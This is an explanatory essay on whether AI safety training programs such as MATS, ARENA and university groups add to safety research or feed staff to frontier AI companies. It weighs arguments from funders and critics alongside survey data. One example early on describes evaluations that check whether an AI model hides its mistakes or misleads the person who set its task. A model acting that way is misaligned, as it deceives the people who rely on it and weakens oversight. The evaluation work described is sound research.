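# Does AI safety field-building help or backfire? Training programs, fellowships and capabilities spillover

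## What AI safety field-building is and why its effect is disputed

AI safety field-building is work that increases the number, skill or coordination of people trying to make advanced AI less dangerous. Funders also call it capacity-building. It includes student groups, courses, research fellowships, career advice and shared offices, as well as the grants that pay for them. Much of it happens in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, near the companies whose products raise these safety concerns.

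People who run and fund these programs believe that bringing a capable colleague into the field is often worth more than spending the same time on research. Critics say the programs also train staff for the companies building the most powerful systems, spread excitement about AI, and let people in faster than the field can teach them. Much of the disagreement depends on what the same people would have done without the program, which nobody can observe directly.

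### Safety work and capabilities work

Safety work aims to make advanced AI less dangerous, and includes technical research, model testing and policy. Capabilities work makes AI systems more powerful. Jobs of the two kinds can be similar.

An engineer at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, might spend a month building a simulated office with files, an email account, a task for the model and a program that checks the result. She runs a finished model through it several hundred times, reads the logs for cases where the model hid a mistake or misled the person who set the task, and writes a report. An engineer at a start-up that sells reinforcement-learning environments (practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and reward) builds nearly the same thing for a frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which trains the most capable general models.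 The company runs a model through the task many thousands of times and uses the scores to train it.

According to *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, a modern AI system consists of trillions of adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers after a good output to make similar outputs more likely. The start-up engineer's score is used to train the model in this way, while the Apollo engineer's score goes into a written report. Both jobs draw equally on programming, machine learning and the ability to spot badly designed tests, and either engineer could do the other's job within weeks.

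AI progress depends partly on people. 80,000 Hours attributes recent progress to computing power, which developers have increased more than fourfold a year since 2010, and to better algorithms, which come from a fast-growing research workforce. A program that trains good engineers could therefore add to either safety or capabilities work.

People can face a direct choice between a technology job and an AI safety program. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes someone at a picnic about slowing AI down who had just turned down a software engineering job at Amazon, at nearly $200,000 a year, for a fellowship at an AI safety nonprofit that paid a third as much. The Amazon job may have had nothing to do with frontier models, so the story is weak evidence about capabilities work. It does show that safety programs may have to recruit people who have much better-paid offers.

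Some jobs don't fall clearly on either side. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answers they prefer. This makes the model better behaved and also more useful to customers, and critics within the field have long worried that safety researchers who worked on it sped up AI progress. Some now have the same worry about model testing, which is the Apollo engineer's job, and about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

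### From outreach to a job

People in the field call the steps that turn a newcomer into a working researcher a talent pipeline. It starts with outreach through books, blogs, videos, career advice like that from 80,000 Hours, and above all university groups. The Harvard AI Safety Team, for example, has run a reading group and retreats where students meet professional researchers. Kairos, a small organization, funds and advises such groups at many universities.

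The next step is an introductory course. BlueDot Impact, a London organization, runs one on strategy for artificial general intelligence (AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as a person can) and another on the governance of frontier AI. People who want to do technical work then need engineering skills, which they can get at a bootcamp. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory on a personal website, lists ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) as a four-to-five-week program in London that covers travel, housing and meals, for applicants who know Python and basic linear algebra, calculus and probability. ARENA also publishes its whole curriculum, so anyone can study it for any purpose.

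People usually get research jobs in AI safety through a mentored fellowship, in which they spend some months on one project under an experienced researcher and try to finish with a paper. LASR Labs in London does this with small teams over 13 weeks. The best-known fellowship is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, formerly ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), in Berkeley and London. For the 12-week cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS (2026) offered $6,400 a month, housing, meals and travel, and up to $16,000 a month of computing power on the technical tracks. Its mentors come from nonprofits such as Redwood Research and from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In its earlier call for the autumn 2026 cohort, MATS (2026) announced a move to three fellowships a year and a new track for people who want to found organizations or do field-building.

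Places in AI safety training programs are scarce. A May 2026 roadmap cited by cleverhack lists acceptance rates of 3 to 10 percent for selective full-time programs and near 20 percent for part-time remote ones. Anthropic's fellowship accepted about 1.6 percent of more than 2,000 applicants.

After a fellowship, participants take jobs at nonprofits, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, universities or AI companies. Some need longer to get there, and a newer option for them is a residency. In August 2026 MATS (2026) opened applications for a residency of 6 to 24 months for up to 30 experienced researchers a year. One track is open to, among others, "MATS alumni temporarily unable to join a frontier lab". This wording suggests that moving from a fellowship to a frontier company has become ordinary, but it doesn't specify whether those jobs are in safety.

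Few people pass through every stage in order. The founder of Apollo Research got a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, in his first week at university in 2015. He studied cognitive science and computer science, then began a doctorate in machine learning. In 2022 he started safety research on the side with a small grant. He paused the doctorate for MATS in early 2023, concluded there that nobody was testing models for deception, and started a company of researchers to do it. He has said that Apollo would not exist without MATS.

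### The size of the field

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. Its capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Some of that went to work on other global catastrophic risks, but AI is now the team's main concern. The team's grantees include MATS, BlueDot Impact, 80,000 Hours and many university groups. Its 11 staff make up a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmakers.

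MATS is one example of this growth. Its pilot round had five participants, and by 2024 it had supported 213 people. By its own count, it had supported more than 630 by August 2026, and they had co-authored over 215 papers. MATS says that it "accelerated" these researchers, which implies that they would have progressed more slowly without it.

Nobody has counted everyone in the field. The most recent public estimate from an organization in the field comes from 80,000 Hours, which says that probably around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, meaning getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend and containing them if they do not. For several other AI risks, it puts the number in the tens. It estimates that under 10,000 human researchers work on frontier AI. These are round numbers, and 80,000 Hours recruits for the field and has an interest in showing how few people work in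 it.

A more detailed count from 2025 gave a total of the same order of magnitude. It covered about 120 organizations, with the staff of each estimated from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and found roughly 600 full-time equivalents on technical safety and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The same method had given 300 and 100 in 2022. The count leaves out people who spend only part of their time on safety, and it may well miss some staff inside the large companies, where job titles are a poor guide to who works on safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg opinion column, roughly estimated staffing at the AI companies and concluded that the people focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

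A spring 2026 estimate put the number of people finishing technical AI safety fellowships that year at 2,000 to 2,500, which is large compared with those totals. Some of them take part from home and part-time, and some do more than one fellowship, so the number of new full-time researchers must be a good deal smaller. Even so, safety organizations cannot hire all of these people unless they grow very quickly, and the rest will use their training elsewhere.

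### What the dispute is about

Capabilities spillover is capabilities work that happens because of a safety program, through its alumni, its publicity or the companies it helps to start. It is hard to measure because doing so requires estimating the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the program. The question is whether a given program adds more to safety than to capabilities, relative to that counterfactual.

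A list of alumni and their employers cannot show a program's effect, because it leaves out what they would have done otherwise. Suppose a fellowship trains ten people, of whom eight go on to safety work and two to capabilities work. If five of the eight would have done safety work anyway, the program added three safety researchers. It also added two capabilities researchers if those two would otherwise have stayed in physics, but none if they were already headed to an AI company. If the three added safety researchers would otherwise have taken capabilities jobs, the program also removed three people from capabilities work. The list would be the same in all of these cases. Employers might also have filled the jobs with similar people, which would make the program's effect on both fields smaller.

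Even an accurate count of the researchers who go into safety and capabilities work would not settle the dispute, because one researcher's capabilities work does not necessarily do as much harm as another's safety work does good. Someone who thinks AI safety lacks time more than anything else will accept much less spillover than someone who thinks faster AI development does little harm.

Critics point to four channels through which a program could do harm:

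- Alumni may go into capabilities work with the skills and contacts that the program gave them.
- Publicity about how powerful AI could become may draw talented people and investors into building it.
- Alumni may found companies that advance the technology, a worry that feeds on the ties between the safety community and the beginnings of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.
- Fast growth may bring dilution, a fall in the average understanding, judgment or motivation of the people in the field.

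Dilution is a separate concern from spillover because it could weaken the field even if no alumni worked on capabilities. Safety work can also backfire in ways that have little to do with recruitment, such as by giving the public a false sense of security or polarizing the politics of AI. Those objections apply to safety work no matter how few people do it.

Arguments about whether AI safety field-building does more good than harm often conflate two questions. The historical question is whether the world is safer than it would have been if nobody had tried to build the field. The marginal question is whether starting one more course, fellowship or university group now would make it safer. Someone can consistently answer yes to one and no to the other.

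Someone who thinks early AI safety outreach did great damage could still support a new program, particularly one that trains policy staff and doesn't teach people to build models. They might argue that early outreach did harm because it reached a few gifted and wealthy people when few others took powerful AI seriously, and some of them went on to build it. A student group that opens in 2027 is unlikely to repeat that, because the companies already exist and, as Marketplace reports, fear of losing control of AI has burst into national conversation in the United States.

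Someone could just as coherently admire everything the field has done but doubt the value of another entry-level cohort and prefer to fund research managers. The first few hundred researchers founded the organizations and wrote the research agendas that later researchers work on. Junior researchers who join today compete for the attention of a few senior people, and hiring managers mostly complain about a shortage of staff who can work without supervision.

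A funder deciding on a grant, or a student deciding whether to apply, can act only on the marginal question. The history is still useful evidence because it shows how earlier organizers' expectations turned out, but those programs drew on a much smaller field and their participants faced a very different job market.

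## The case that training programs multiply safety work

People who fund and run AI safety training programs defend them mainly by arguing that a little of one person's time can bring in many years of other people's work. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, gives the fullest recent version of this argument in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Her team funds many of these programs, so she is defending her own grants. She wrote it partly because she thinks too few people want to do capacity-building work.

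### The multiplier argument

A researcher with spare time can spend it on her own safety work or on getting an equally talented friend to do safety work for the rest of his career. Bergal argues that recruiting the friend is most likely worth more, because it almost doubles the researcher's lifetime contribution. People in the field call this the multiplier effect.

Some invented numbers show how strong the effect could be. If the researcher and her friend each have 40 working years left, and she spends one of hers persuading him to join the field, the field gets 79 years of work instead of 40. Her year of persuasion breaks even if it raises his chance of joining by 2.5 percentage points. But if he was going to join anyway and she only gets him there six months sooner, the field loses a year of her work and gains half a year of his. She would have to speed up more than two such friends in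 that year to come out ahead.

Bergal says the argument depends on how valuable the researcher's own work would have been and how tractable it is to change the careers of equally able people. She admits she has no rigorous way to compare the value of the research forgone with that of capacity-building. Her intuition is that many of the people who only just get hired at places like Apollo Research, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams could found or help lead a top capacity-building organization, and would do more good there. She made a similar choice herself. From 2021 she split her time between grants for technical research and grants for capacity-building, then moved to capacity-building full-time because she thought that team had several times the impact, perhaps ten times. She thinks technical grantmaking has much better opportunities now than it did then.

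Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, was more cautious when Bergal put her claim about new hires to him. He didn't know how many of them could do such a job, but he thought those who could should strongly consider it. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agrees that the field does too little capacity-building, but he puts more emphasis on researchers doing some of it alongside their research. That makes the first premise easier to satisfy, since a researcher who mentors a student for a few weeks gives up little of her own work.

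The multiplier also depends on how long the recruit can be useful. One commenter on Bergal's essay guessed that perhaps half of the people who start studying AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. If the friend has only three useful years ahead of him, a year spent persuading him is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of his joining by more than a third. Bergal replied that she has often seen people, including some university students, start doing useful work less than a year after getting involved. She conceded that short timelines count somewhat against outreach to high-school students.

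Julian Hazell, who makes AI governance grants at the same funder, adds practical reasons in *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* (2025). Safety organizations compete for a small pool of people who can contribute immediately, while many able newcomers lack training, contacts and knowledge of the field. He thinks a three-month fellowship can fill those gaps for some of them. He also thinks training is likely to be useful whichever approaches to AI safety turn out to matter most, which nobody yet knows.

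Hazell calls the cost of a fellowship relatively modest, since a program only has to pay each fellow for a few months. Under MATS's terms for January 2027, the 12-week stipend is about $18,000. A technical fellow who used the whole computing allowance would cost about $44,000 more, before housing and staff. Even $62,000 is little to pay for a career in safety, but the cost of each additional career also depends on how many fellows would have had one without the program. Hazell doesn't estimate that number.

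### What people in the field say influenced them

Evidence that outreach and training can change careers comes largely from two surveys that Coefficient Giving ran under its old name, Open Philanthropy. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes the earlier one, which ran from September to November 2020. Most respondents worked on or were interested in longtermist causes, which aim to protect the long-run future. AI was only one of these causes. Staff and advisers invited 242 people whose careers they expected to do an unusual amount of good, and 217 took part. Each could claim $200 for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours.

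*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports that 39 percent of this select group had a doctorate or were working towards one, and 61 percent had studied at one of 15 top universities. They were also far more involved in effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, than the people who answered that movement's own survey the same year.

The organizers had thought that a few community-building efforts might have had over a hundred times as much impact as the rest, but the answers suggested a more even spread. University groups received 65 to 75 percent of the credit that respondents gave to local groups, and the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 40 to 55 percent. When respondents were asked about their few largest influences, about 30 percent of the credit that Rose could assign went to specific people they had dealt with directly.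 That fits Bergal's view that groups work partly by giving newcomers time with professionals, ideally one-on-one.

Her team ran a similar survey in 2023, with 329 respondents who worked on reducing global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included employees of AI companies, staff of safety organizations and promising people early in their careers. The team asked them to name, without prompts, the four things that had mattered most to their career path. Sixty percent named at least one program or organization that the team was funding. The table gives some of the answers Bergal published.

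| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early author on AI risk | 37 | 11% |
| LessWrong, a discussion forum | 12 | 4% |
| Bootcamps at Redwood Research | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

The low figure for MATS is weak evidence about its quality, because the survey answers mostly reflect what happened to people between 2020 and 2022, when MATS was new and had few alumni. For the same reason, Bergal warns against treating the survey as a guide to what works best now.

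She also gives reasons to doubt the percentages themselves. Her team recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through organizations that do capacity-building, so people who had benefited from it were more likely to be in the sample. Respondents also knew who was asking, which may have brought the funder's grantees to mind. The team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data.

A more serious limit is that the respondents were already in or near the field. The survey measured how many of them credited a university group, not how many group members went on to safety work. The 82 people who named a group could have come from groups with 500 members in total or 10,000. Some other members may have gone into capabilities work, and the survey could not count them. Rose similarly describes the 2020 survey as "primarily data about success stories" that captured very little about people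 who started towards longtermist work and then left. The organizers asked whether each influence had hindered respondents, and few said so, but anyone the community had driven away completely was unlikely to have been invited.

The results also depend on how the funder defines success. In the 2020 results, Rose places OpenAI in the second tier of influences that had helped respondents do good. It ranked there largely because its own employees credited it, and the funder's advisers had rated those employees' careers as especially valuable. Someone who thinks working at OpenAI does harm would count some of these careers as harmful.

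The respondents' answers also don't show whether they would have reached the field without the influences they named. The personal accounts Bergal published differ a good deal on this. Hazell told her that he would probably have entered AI governance eventually, but that a career grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster. Catherine Brewer, another grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, guessed that the people around her at Oxford had led her to take AI safety seriously about six months sooner. Both accounts are close to the weak case in the invented example, though an early start may have led Hazell and Brewer to opportunities they would otherwise have missed.

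Neel Nanda's account is closer to the strong case. He expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a full-time job at Jane Street, a trading firm. A call with 80,000 Hours at university had convinced him that he was being too perfectionist about safety careers and put him in touch with researchers. He chose a year of safety internships instead of the job and now does research at Google DeepMind. If he would otherwise have become a trader, the influences that brought him in may have added a whole career to AI safety without moving anyone into or out of capabilities work.

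### Apollo Research and the testimony for MATS

The strongest testimony for a fellowship comes from Marius Hobbhahn, the Apollo Research founder, who credits MATS with the company's existence. He told Bergal that the fellowship gave him time to develop a research agenda and run experiments, and that he found his first colleagues there. A few months of training led to an organization that employs other safety researchers, a much larger effect than recruiting one friend. Bergal says she cherry-picked her examples to some extent, so Apollo shows what a fellowship can do at its best but is weak evidence about the average one.

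Hobbhahn also credits other help. A personal grant settled his worries about money and a stable career, and gave him confidence because somebody had been willing to bet on him. People in the Bay Area, including his MATS mentor Evan Hubinger, encouraged him to try. Philanthropists then provided the starting capital. He may well be right that Apollo would not exist without MATS, but the donors might have been just as necessary. In that case, MATS and the donors could each truthfully claim credit for the whole organization, and adding up their claims would count it twice. The 2023 survey has the same problem, since each respondent could credit four influences for one career.

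Shlegeris told Bergal that he sees Redwood and MATS as products of two different philosophies about how to increase the amount of technical safety research. He finds it very unclear which has done better, but he thinks MATS is at least competitive. He credits it with helping to produce a huge amount of research that he is glad exists, and he said that any rule of thumb against working on MATS early on "seems to have gotten wrecked by posterity".

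Shlegeris thinks capacity-building has left the world better off each year, although he told Bergal that he didn't know how her team currently divides its money. His view is some evidence for these programs because he runs Redwood, an alternative to them, and has reason to prefer it. But he has also gained from MATS, since Redwood hires its alumni. Adam Kaufman, a researcher at Redwood, met Shlegeris at a retreat for the Harvard group, did MATS at Redwood and stayed.

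### The shortage of founders and trainers

Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that if training multiplies safety work, the people who can set up and run training may be scarcer than the researchers they train. After taking part in the MATS pilot, Kidd sent an organizer a document about how he would improve the program, and the organizers invited him to join them. His career is an example of another benefit Hazell claims for fellowships, that the people they train often go on to train others.

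Kidd argues that the primary constraints on the field's growth are training programs and founders, not interest in AI safety. Mentor applications to MATS are growing by a factor of 2.2 a year and fellow applications by 1.8, while the number of researchers deployed in the field is growing by only 1.25. He wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years, but at its current rate it would grow about sixfold. Tenfold growth would require a factor of about 1.33 a year, and hundredfold growth about 1.78, close to the current growth in fellow applications.

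The growth rates are weaker evidence than they look because one person can apply to several programs, and a rising stipend or better publicity can increase applications without increasing the number of people who would make good researchers. Some people also worry that faster growth may lower quality. A shortage of jobs might also explain the gap between applications and deployed researchers. More founders would ease that shortage by starting organizations that hire, but more fellowships alone would not.

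Kidd thinks the field discourages people from founding organizations. Researchers often get more status, better pay and easier access to offices and advisers than founders do, so ambitious newcomers choose research. The people who worry most about AI also tend to be skeptical and risk-averse, which makes them poorly suited to starting organizations. Grantmakers have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organizations. Kidd wants funders to invite proposals for new organizations and career advisers to treat founding one as a standard path.

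Kidd disputes the objection that the field lacks good research ideas for new organizations to pursue. He argues that many existing research agendas could absorb more people, and that most smart people still work outside the field, so recruiting them should produce new ideas. He also disputes the objection that good founders succeed without help, pointing to the start-up incubator Y Combinator, which has helped to produce some great companies, and to his own experience. He says he would probably have struggled to make the contacts that helped MATS grow without a workshop in Berkeley in the winter of 2021–22.

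Grantmakers may be scarce as well as founders. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a post from Coefficient Giving, agrees that a lack of available founders holds back new organizations, but says grantmakers can find more by spending more time looking. It also says that much of Coefficient Giving's success so far has come from people outside its immediate networks. The founder shortage Kidd describes is therefore partly a shortage of grantmakers to look for founders, which a funder can fix by hiring.

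Kidd discloses his conflict of interest as a founder and field-builder, and he describes his essay as "a lot of hot takes" with less evidence than he would like. Oliver Habryka replied that scaling up the field mostly supplies talent to the frontier AI companies. Kidd answered that he knew of only two start-ups from the safety community that sell reinforcement-learning data, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organizations that promote AI safety, but he said there were surely other start-ups that set safety back. His count also weights every organization equally, though one successful supplier of training data could matter more than dozens of small nonprofits.

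### Bergal's account of the harms

Bergal accepts that capacity-building can do harm. A program can misrepresent important ideas to a wide audience, put off people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, or give influence to people who make the field worse. She counts Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist donor whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in fraud, among the substantial harms of the wider movement. Her best guess is still that the groups working on global catastrophic risks have done much more good than harm. She expects most new projects to do good if thoughtful people who know the field well run them.

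Her essay doesn't discuss capabilities spillover in any detail, but a commenter argued that earlier field-building led, loosely speaking, to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that counting those companies probably makes the whole effort strongly harmful so far. Bergal replied that anyone who blames field-building for the companies should also credit it for the movement concerned with catastrophic risks. She doubts that, without field-building, AI would have arrived enough later to give society time to prepare. She thinks that without the movement, society would have faced the same dangers with less awareness of them.

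For new programs, she argues instead that any further acceleration from field-building will probably be much smaller than whatever it caused in the past, because so much money and interest now flows into AI for other reasons. She thinks that for most programs the ratio of people added to work on catastrophic risks to acceleration of AI "will look extremely favorable". She gives no figure for the ratio, and one cannot be calculated from her surveys because they reached few of the people who would lower it. She advises skeptics to judge each kind of program separately, since someone who distrusts one may still find another worth supporting.

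## The case that programs supply the companies building frontier AI

Bergal's multiplier argument assumes that the people a program brings in go on to make AI safer. Some critics think many of them end up strengthening the frontier AI companies instead. Oliver Habryka makes the fullest version of this case. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, and has spent much of his career building infrastructure for people who worry about AI.

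In his reply to *AI safety undervalues founders*, Habryka agrees with Kidd that more people should start organizations, but complains that growth in the field mostly supplies frontier AI companies. He points out that anyone who only wants a bigger field could work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can absorb a great many people, and he thinks doing so would often have quite bad consequences.

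### How a fellowship could feed a frontier company

A hypothetical physics graduate is mildly worried about AI and wants an interesting career. A safety fellowship offers her a stipend and a mentor, so she applies. Over three months she learns to train and test language models. She leaves with a paper, a reference from a well-known researcher and the name of a selective program on her CV. The safety nonprofits she likes have few openings. A frontier company wants the same skills, pays several times as much and impresses her friends, so she takes a job there on a safety team. A year later her manager asks her to help train the next model, and she agrees, using the skills the fellowship had promised to teach her.

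MATS does teach the skills this argument is about. Habryka guessed that mentors' ratings of its fellows had risen because MATS had added mentors who mainly want machine-learning skill and had found a way to connect people with machine-learning jobs. Kidd replied that this was basically correct, and that a growing number of mentors care more about whether a fellow can carry out research than about knowledge of AI safety strategy. He sees that as a strength. MATS has often tried workshops and reading groups on strategy, but fellows took less interest in them than in MATS's seminars.

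The credential's effect is harder to measure, but MATS advertises where its alumni work. *Apply to MATS 9.0*, a recruitment notice, names Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI first among their employers. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* includes a profile of a researcher who joined Anthropic after the program and has since mentored several cohorts of fellows. Such mentors give newcomers a contact inside a frontier company.

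Habryka argues that a program leading to jobs at employers that just want machine-learning researchers will attract the most applicants, because those employers have the most money and their jobs are among the best paid and most prestigious in the world. This fits one account from inside MATS, in which alumni worried most about the software engineering skills they needed to pass AI companies' coding tests. Their next concern was publishing at leading conferences, which helps people get research jobs at those companies or places in top doctoral programs. But the account is one person's impression, and a fellow who wants to join a company's safety team may have to pass the same tests.

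Programs also cannot easily tell how strongly an applicant cares about safety. MATS addressed its summer 2026 call to "ambitious people from a wide range of backgrounds", which describes both the hypothetical physicist and someone who would never work on capabilities.

Habryka doesn't think a safety job title solves the problem, because he believes working at a frontier company has pressured huge numbers of safety researchers to understate how dangerous AI is and how hard it is to make safe. Kidd sees more value in these jobs. He doesn't welcome the companies' growth, but he thinks it would be worse if the supply of safety researchers failed to keep up. He wants to reduce the alignment tax, the extra cost of making AI systems safe, and would like more people to do safety work at Anthropic.

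Frontier companies can also gain from safety programs without hiring anyone. Habryka expects that encouraging young people to start safety organizations will, by default, lead them to build loosely safety-related reinforcement-learning environments and sell them to the big companies. He guesses that this makes things worse, though he isn't confident. Kidd counted only two such start-ups, but this didn't reassure Habryka, because the business had only recently become highly profitable. He offered to bet that many more would appear within one or two years, a prediction that can be checked in late 2027.

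### The closing of the Lightcone offices

Habryka had acted on similar worries several years earlier. In August 2021 Lightcone opened an office space in Berkeley for people working on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) and for others from the effective altruist community and the rationalist community, the people around LessWrong who try to improve how they reason. In total, between 500 and 600 people used the space, and rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month. Lightcone closed it in March 2023. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) contains the messages in which Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace explained the decision.

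Habryka wrote that the offices were only as valuable as the community they served. He had begun to doubt that community even before FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed. He now feared that Lightcone's work would "pretty indiscriminately grow and accelerate the things around us".

One of his reasons bears directly on training programs. He thought the field was starting to treat machine-learning skill as if it were skill in making AI safe, so newcomers felt they needed advanced technical knowledge before they could contribute. He also thought the field was adopting the machine-learning community's ideas about who deserves status, and he believed those ideas encouraged people to build dangerous systems. If he is right, a program can make its alumni more likely to join a frontier company just by passing on those ideas.

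Pace had interviewed the leaders of three organizations based in the offices and 13 other people who worked there. He thought many newcomers to effective altruism were looking for an interesting, well-paid job among nice people. One interviewee often couldn't tell whether a newcomer was interested in some research or trying to learn how to get rewards, because both kinds asked much the same questions. Pace also thought it had been a mistake to host MATS participants for two and a half months without knowing them better. He would have preferred to run a workshop of about four days first, then invest further in a smaller number of the best people.

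These are the impressions of two people, and both qualified them. Pace learned of new benefits of the offices from his interviews and became more hopeful about similar projects. Habryka suspected that he was partly just unhappy to see his social world become more professional, and that people in that position often invent sophisticated reasons to prefer the old ways.

A field-builder in France was surprised to learn that the offices had steered people towards organizations such as the AI companies, and wrote that people in France who learned about the risks wanted to slow the companies down or work on alignment. Another commenter had the impression that people at the offices strongly disapproved of speeding up AI. If those accounts are accurate, a program's culture can counteract some of the pull of pay and prestige.

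Lightcone later opened Lighthaven, a venue that mostly hosts events and programs. When a commenter asked what had changed, the Lightcone team said that Lighthaven charges for most things, which makes people less sycophantic towards its staff. The team added that Lighthaven gives long-term space to only 10 to 20 people, whom Lightcone feels good about supporting, compared with more than 100 at the old offices. Lightcone had decided to continue field-building but be choosier about whom it helped.

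### The 2023 letter to MATS

*An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (2023), which uses an earlier name for MATS, criticized the program for a different reason. Its writer argued that independent alignment researchers need to be unusually good at the philosophy of science because their field has no settled methods. In the writer's view, machine-learning courses mostly teach engineering, which is of little use to these researchers unless they plan to study the inner workings of models. The writer wanted MATS to hold many more seminars on scientific method and research strategy.

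One reader replied that the letter mistook MATS for an incubator of independent researchers. As far as the reader could tell, MATS's mission explicitly included placing alumni at organizations like Redwood and Anthropic. MATS then said its aims included preparing people for alignment research jobs at existing organizations and helping them found new ones. It added that some alumni might build their skills in industry first to help with alignment later.

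The letter's writer accepted that someone joining a company team with a clear agenda needs less philosophy, but said that preparing employees for OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind was clearly not the program's only purpose. Nobody in the exchange objected to placing people at those companies. So MATS intended part of what Habryka describes as a failure, at least where the jobs were in alignment. The route through industry is easier to criticize, because a program can describe a capabilities job as preparation for safety work that may never happen.

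### How the safety community helps companies recruit

The companies would find it harder to hire safety researchers if the researchers' friends disapproved. An Astral Codex Ten essay from when OpenAI was best known for GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E illustrated the problem with an analogy. It asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as one "fossil fuel community" whose members all go to the same parties. If safety and capabilities researchers mix in the same way, a safety researcher can move to capabilities work without losing friends.

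The essay still advised the field not to campaign against the companies. The companies funded good safety teams and gave them access to the latest models, and the field might lose both if it ran a hostile campaign. A campaign might also put off the AI researchers the field hoped to recruit. And since it would mostly shame the companies that cared most about safety, less careful competitors might overtake them.

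Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, argues that the friendly relationship helps the companies because looking serious about safety lets them recruit idealistic people for capabilities research. He adds that competitive pressure can change the job once someone works there, and that managers can order a safety researcher to do work she never signed up for. Ellen had heard third-hand that Google was making DeepMind's safety researchers spend part of their time preparing the Gemini models for release, but he couldn't confirm it.

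His better-documented complaint concerns the 80,000 Hours job board, which described its listings as handpicked to help people tackle the world's most pressing problems. Ellen found that they included prompt engineering, IT support and product engineering jobs at frontier companies. Nine months after he emailed the staff, they had removed one of the jobs he flagged and changed little else. He pointed out that visitors could click straight through to an application without reading the site's advice about the risks of such jobs.

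An 80,000 Hours staff member answered that a job at a frontier company, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some readers, and that the board listed such jobs for this reason. The reply strengthens the critics' case because they usually have to infer that safety organizations send people into non-safety jobs, but here one of the best-known organizations in the field said it recommended some of those jobs on purpose. The exchange took place in early 2024, so it doesn't show what the board recommends now.

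Some readers told Ellen that if safety-minded people refused these jobs, the companies would hire people who cared less about the risks. He replied that the choice isn't just one person's decision. If 80,000 Hours and similar organizations stopped recommending the jobs and explained why, he argued, a whole community would start to see the companies' work as something to restrict. He said he would rather see less talented people join the companies. His argument depends on a public refusal changing many people's minds, and nobody in the discussion could show whether it would.

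### Habryka's test for good and bad programs

In a March 2026 comment on Bergal's essay *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Habryka wrote that some capacity-building is predictably extremely good for the world and some is predictably extremely bad. Another reader asked how to tell the two apart.

Habryka said a program is probably bad if it mostly sends people to places where "the incentives will point towards building more powerful AI systems", or where they will try to become more powerful themselves. In his view, it is probably good if it puts people in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand accurately what is happening with AI. He said no single sentence captured his whole view and he expected many individual exceptions, but he was willing to make fairly confident predictions about whole classes of programs.

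Bergal also thinks people should judge programs individually, so neither she nor Habryka gives a single verdict on all field-building. He agrees with her that field-building deserves credit as well as blame, and would credit it for a public record of early concern about AI risk. He thought it plausible, but not obvious, that its overall effect so far had been strongly negative.

Bergal trusts thoughtful organizers, while Habryka looks at where participants go afterwards and what their new employers reward. An excellent fellowship with thoughtful organizers could satisfy Bergal but not Habryka if most of its graduates joined Anthropic.

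Two programs that teach the same material can get opposite results on the test. If two bootcamps used ARENA's curriculum, and one sent its graduates mainly to Apollo Research and the other mainly to frontier companies, the first would probably pass and the second would fail. A course for journalists who cover AI would probably pass too. Programs that place people in government are harder to classify. An official can help ministers understand AI, which counts in a program's favor, but also gains personal power, which counts against it.

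Another commenter on Bergal's essay hoped that recent recruitment would produce few new employees for AI companies and called that "a plus not a minus". They thought that people in AI safety do most of their good by helping others understand the situation, and very little through research. If so, replacing a research fellowship with a program for writers would sacrifice little, but the loss would be much greater if technical research is essential, because many of the people who can do it are also people the companies want to hire.

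### Which steps need data

The argument that fellowships speed up AI development has several steps, and evidence against any one of them would weaken it. Some steps are mainly claims about incentives, which can be plausible without evidence of how many people respond to those incentives. Other steps need to be supported by records of what happened to particular people.

| Step | What it rests on | What would refute it |
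|---|---|---|
| Fellowships teach skills that frontier companies want | Curricula and mentors' own accounts | Companies find alumni no more skilled than similar applicants who did no fellowship |
| The credential helps people get hired there | Needs data | Applicants who narrowly missed a place get company jobs just as often |
| Frontier companies offer better pay and more prestige | Incentives, which salary data can check | Safety nonprofits match their offers |
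| Alumni without strong motives follow pay and prestige | Incentives | Most of these alumni choose the nonprofit when they have both offers |
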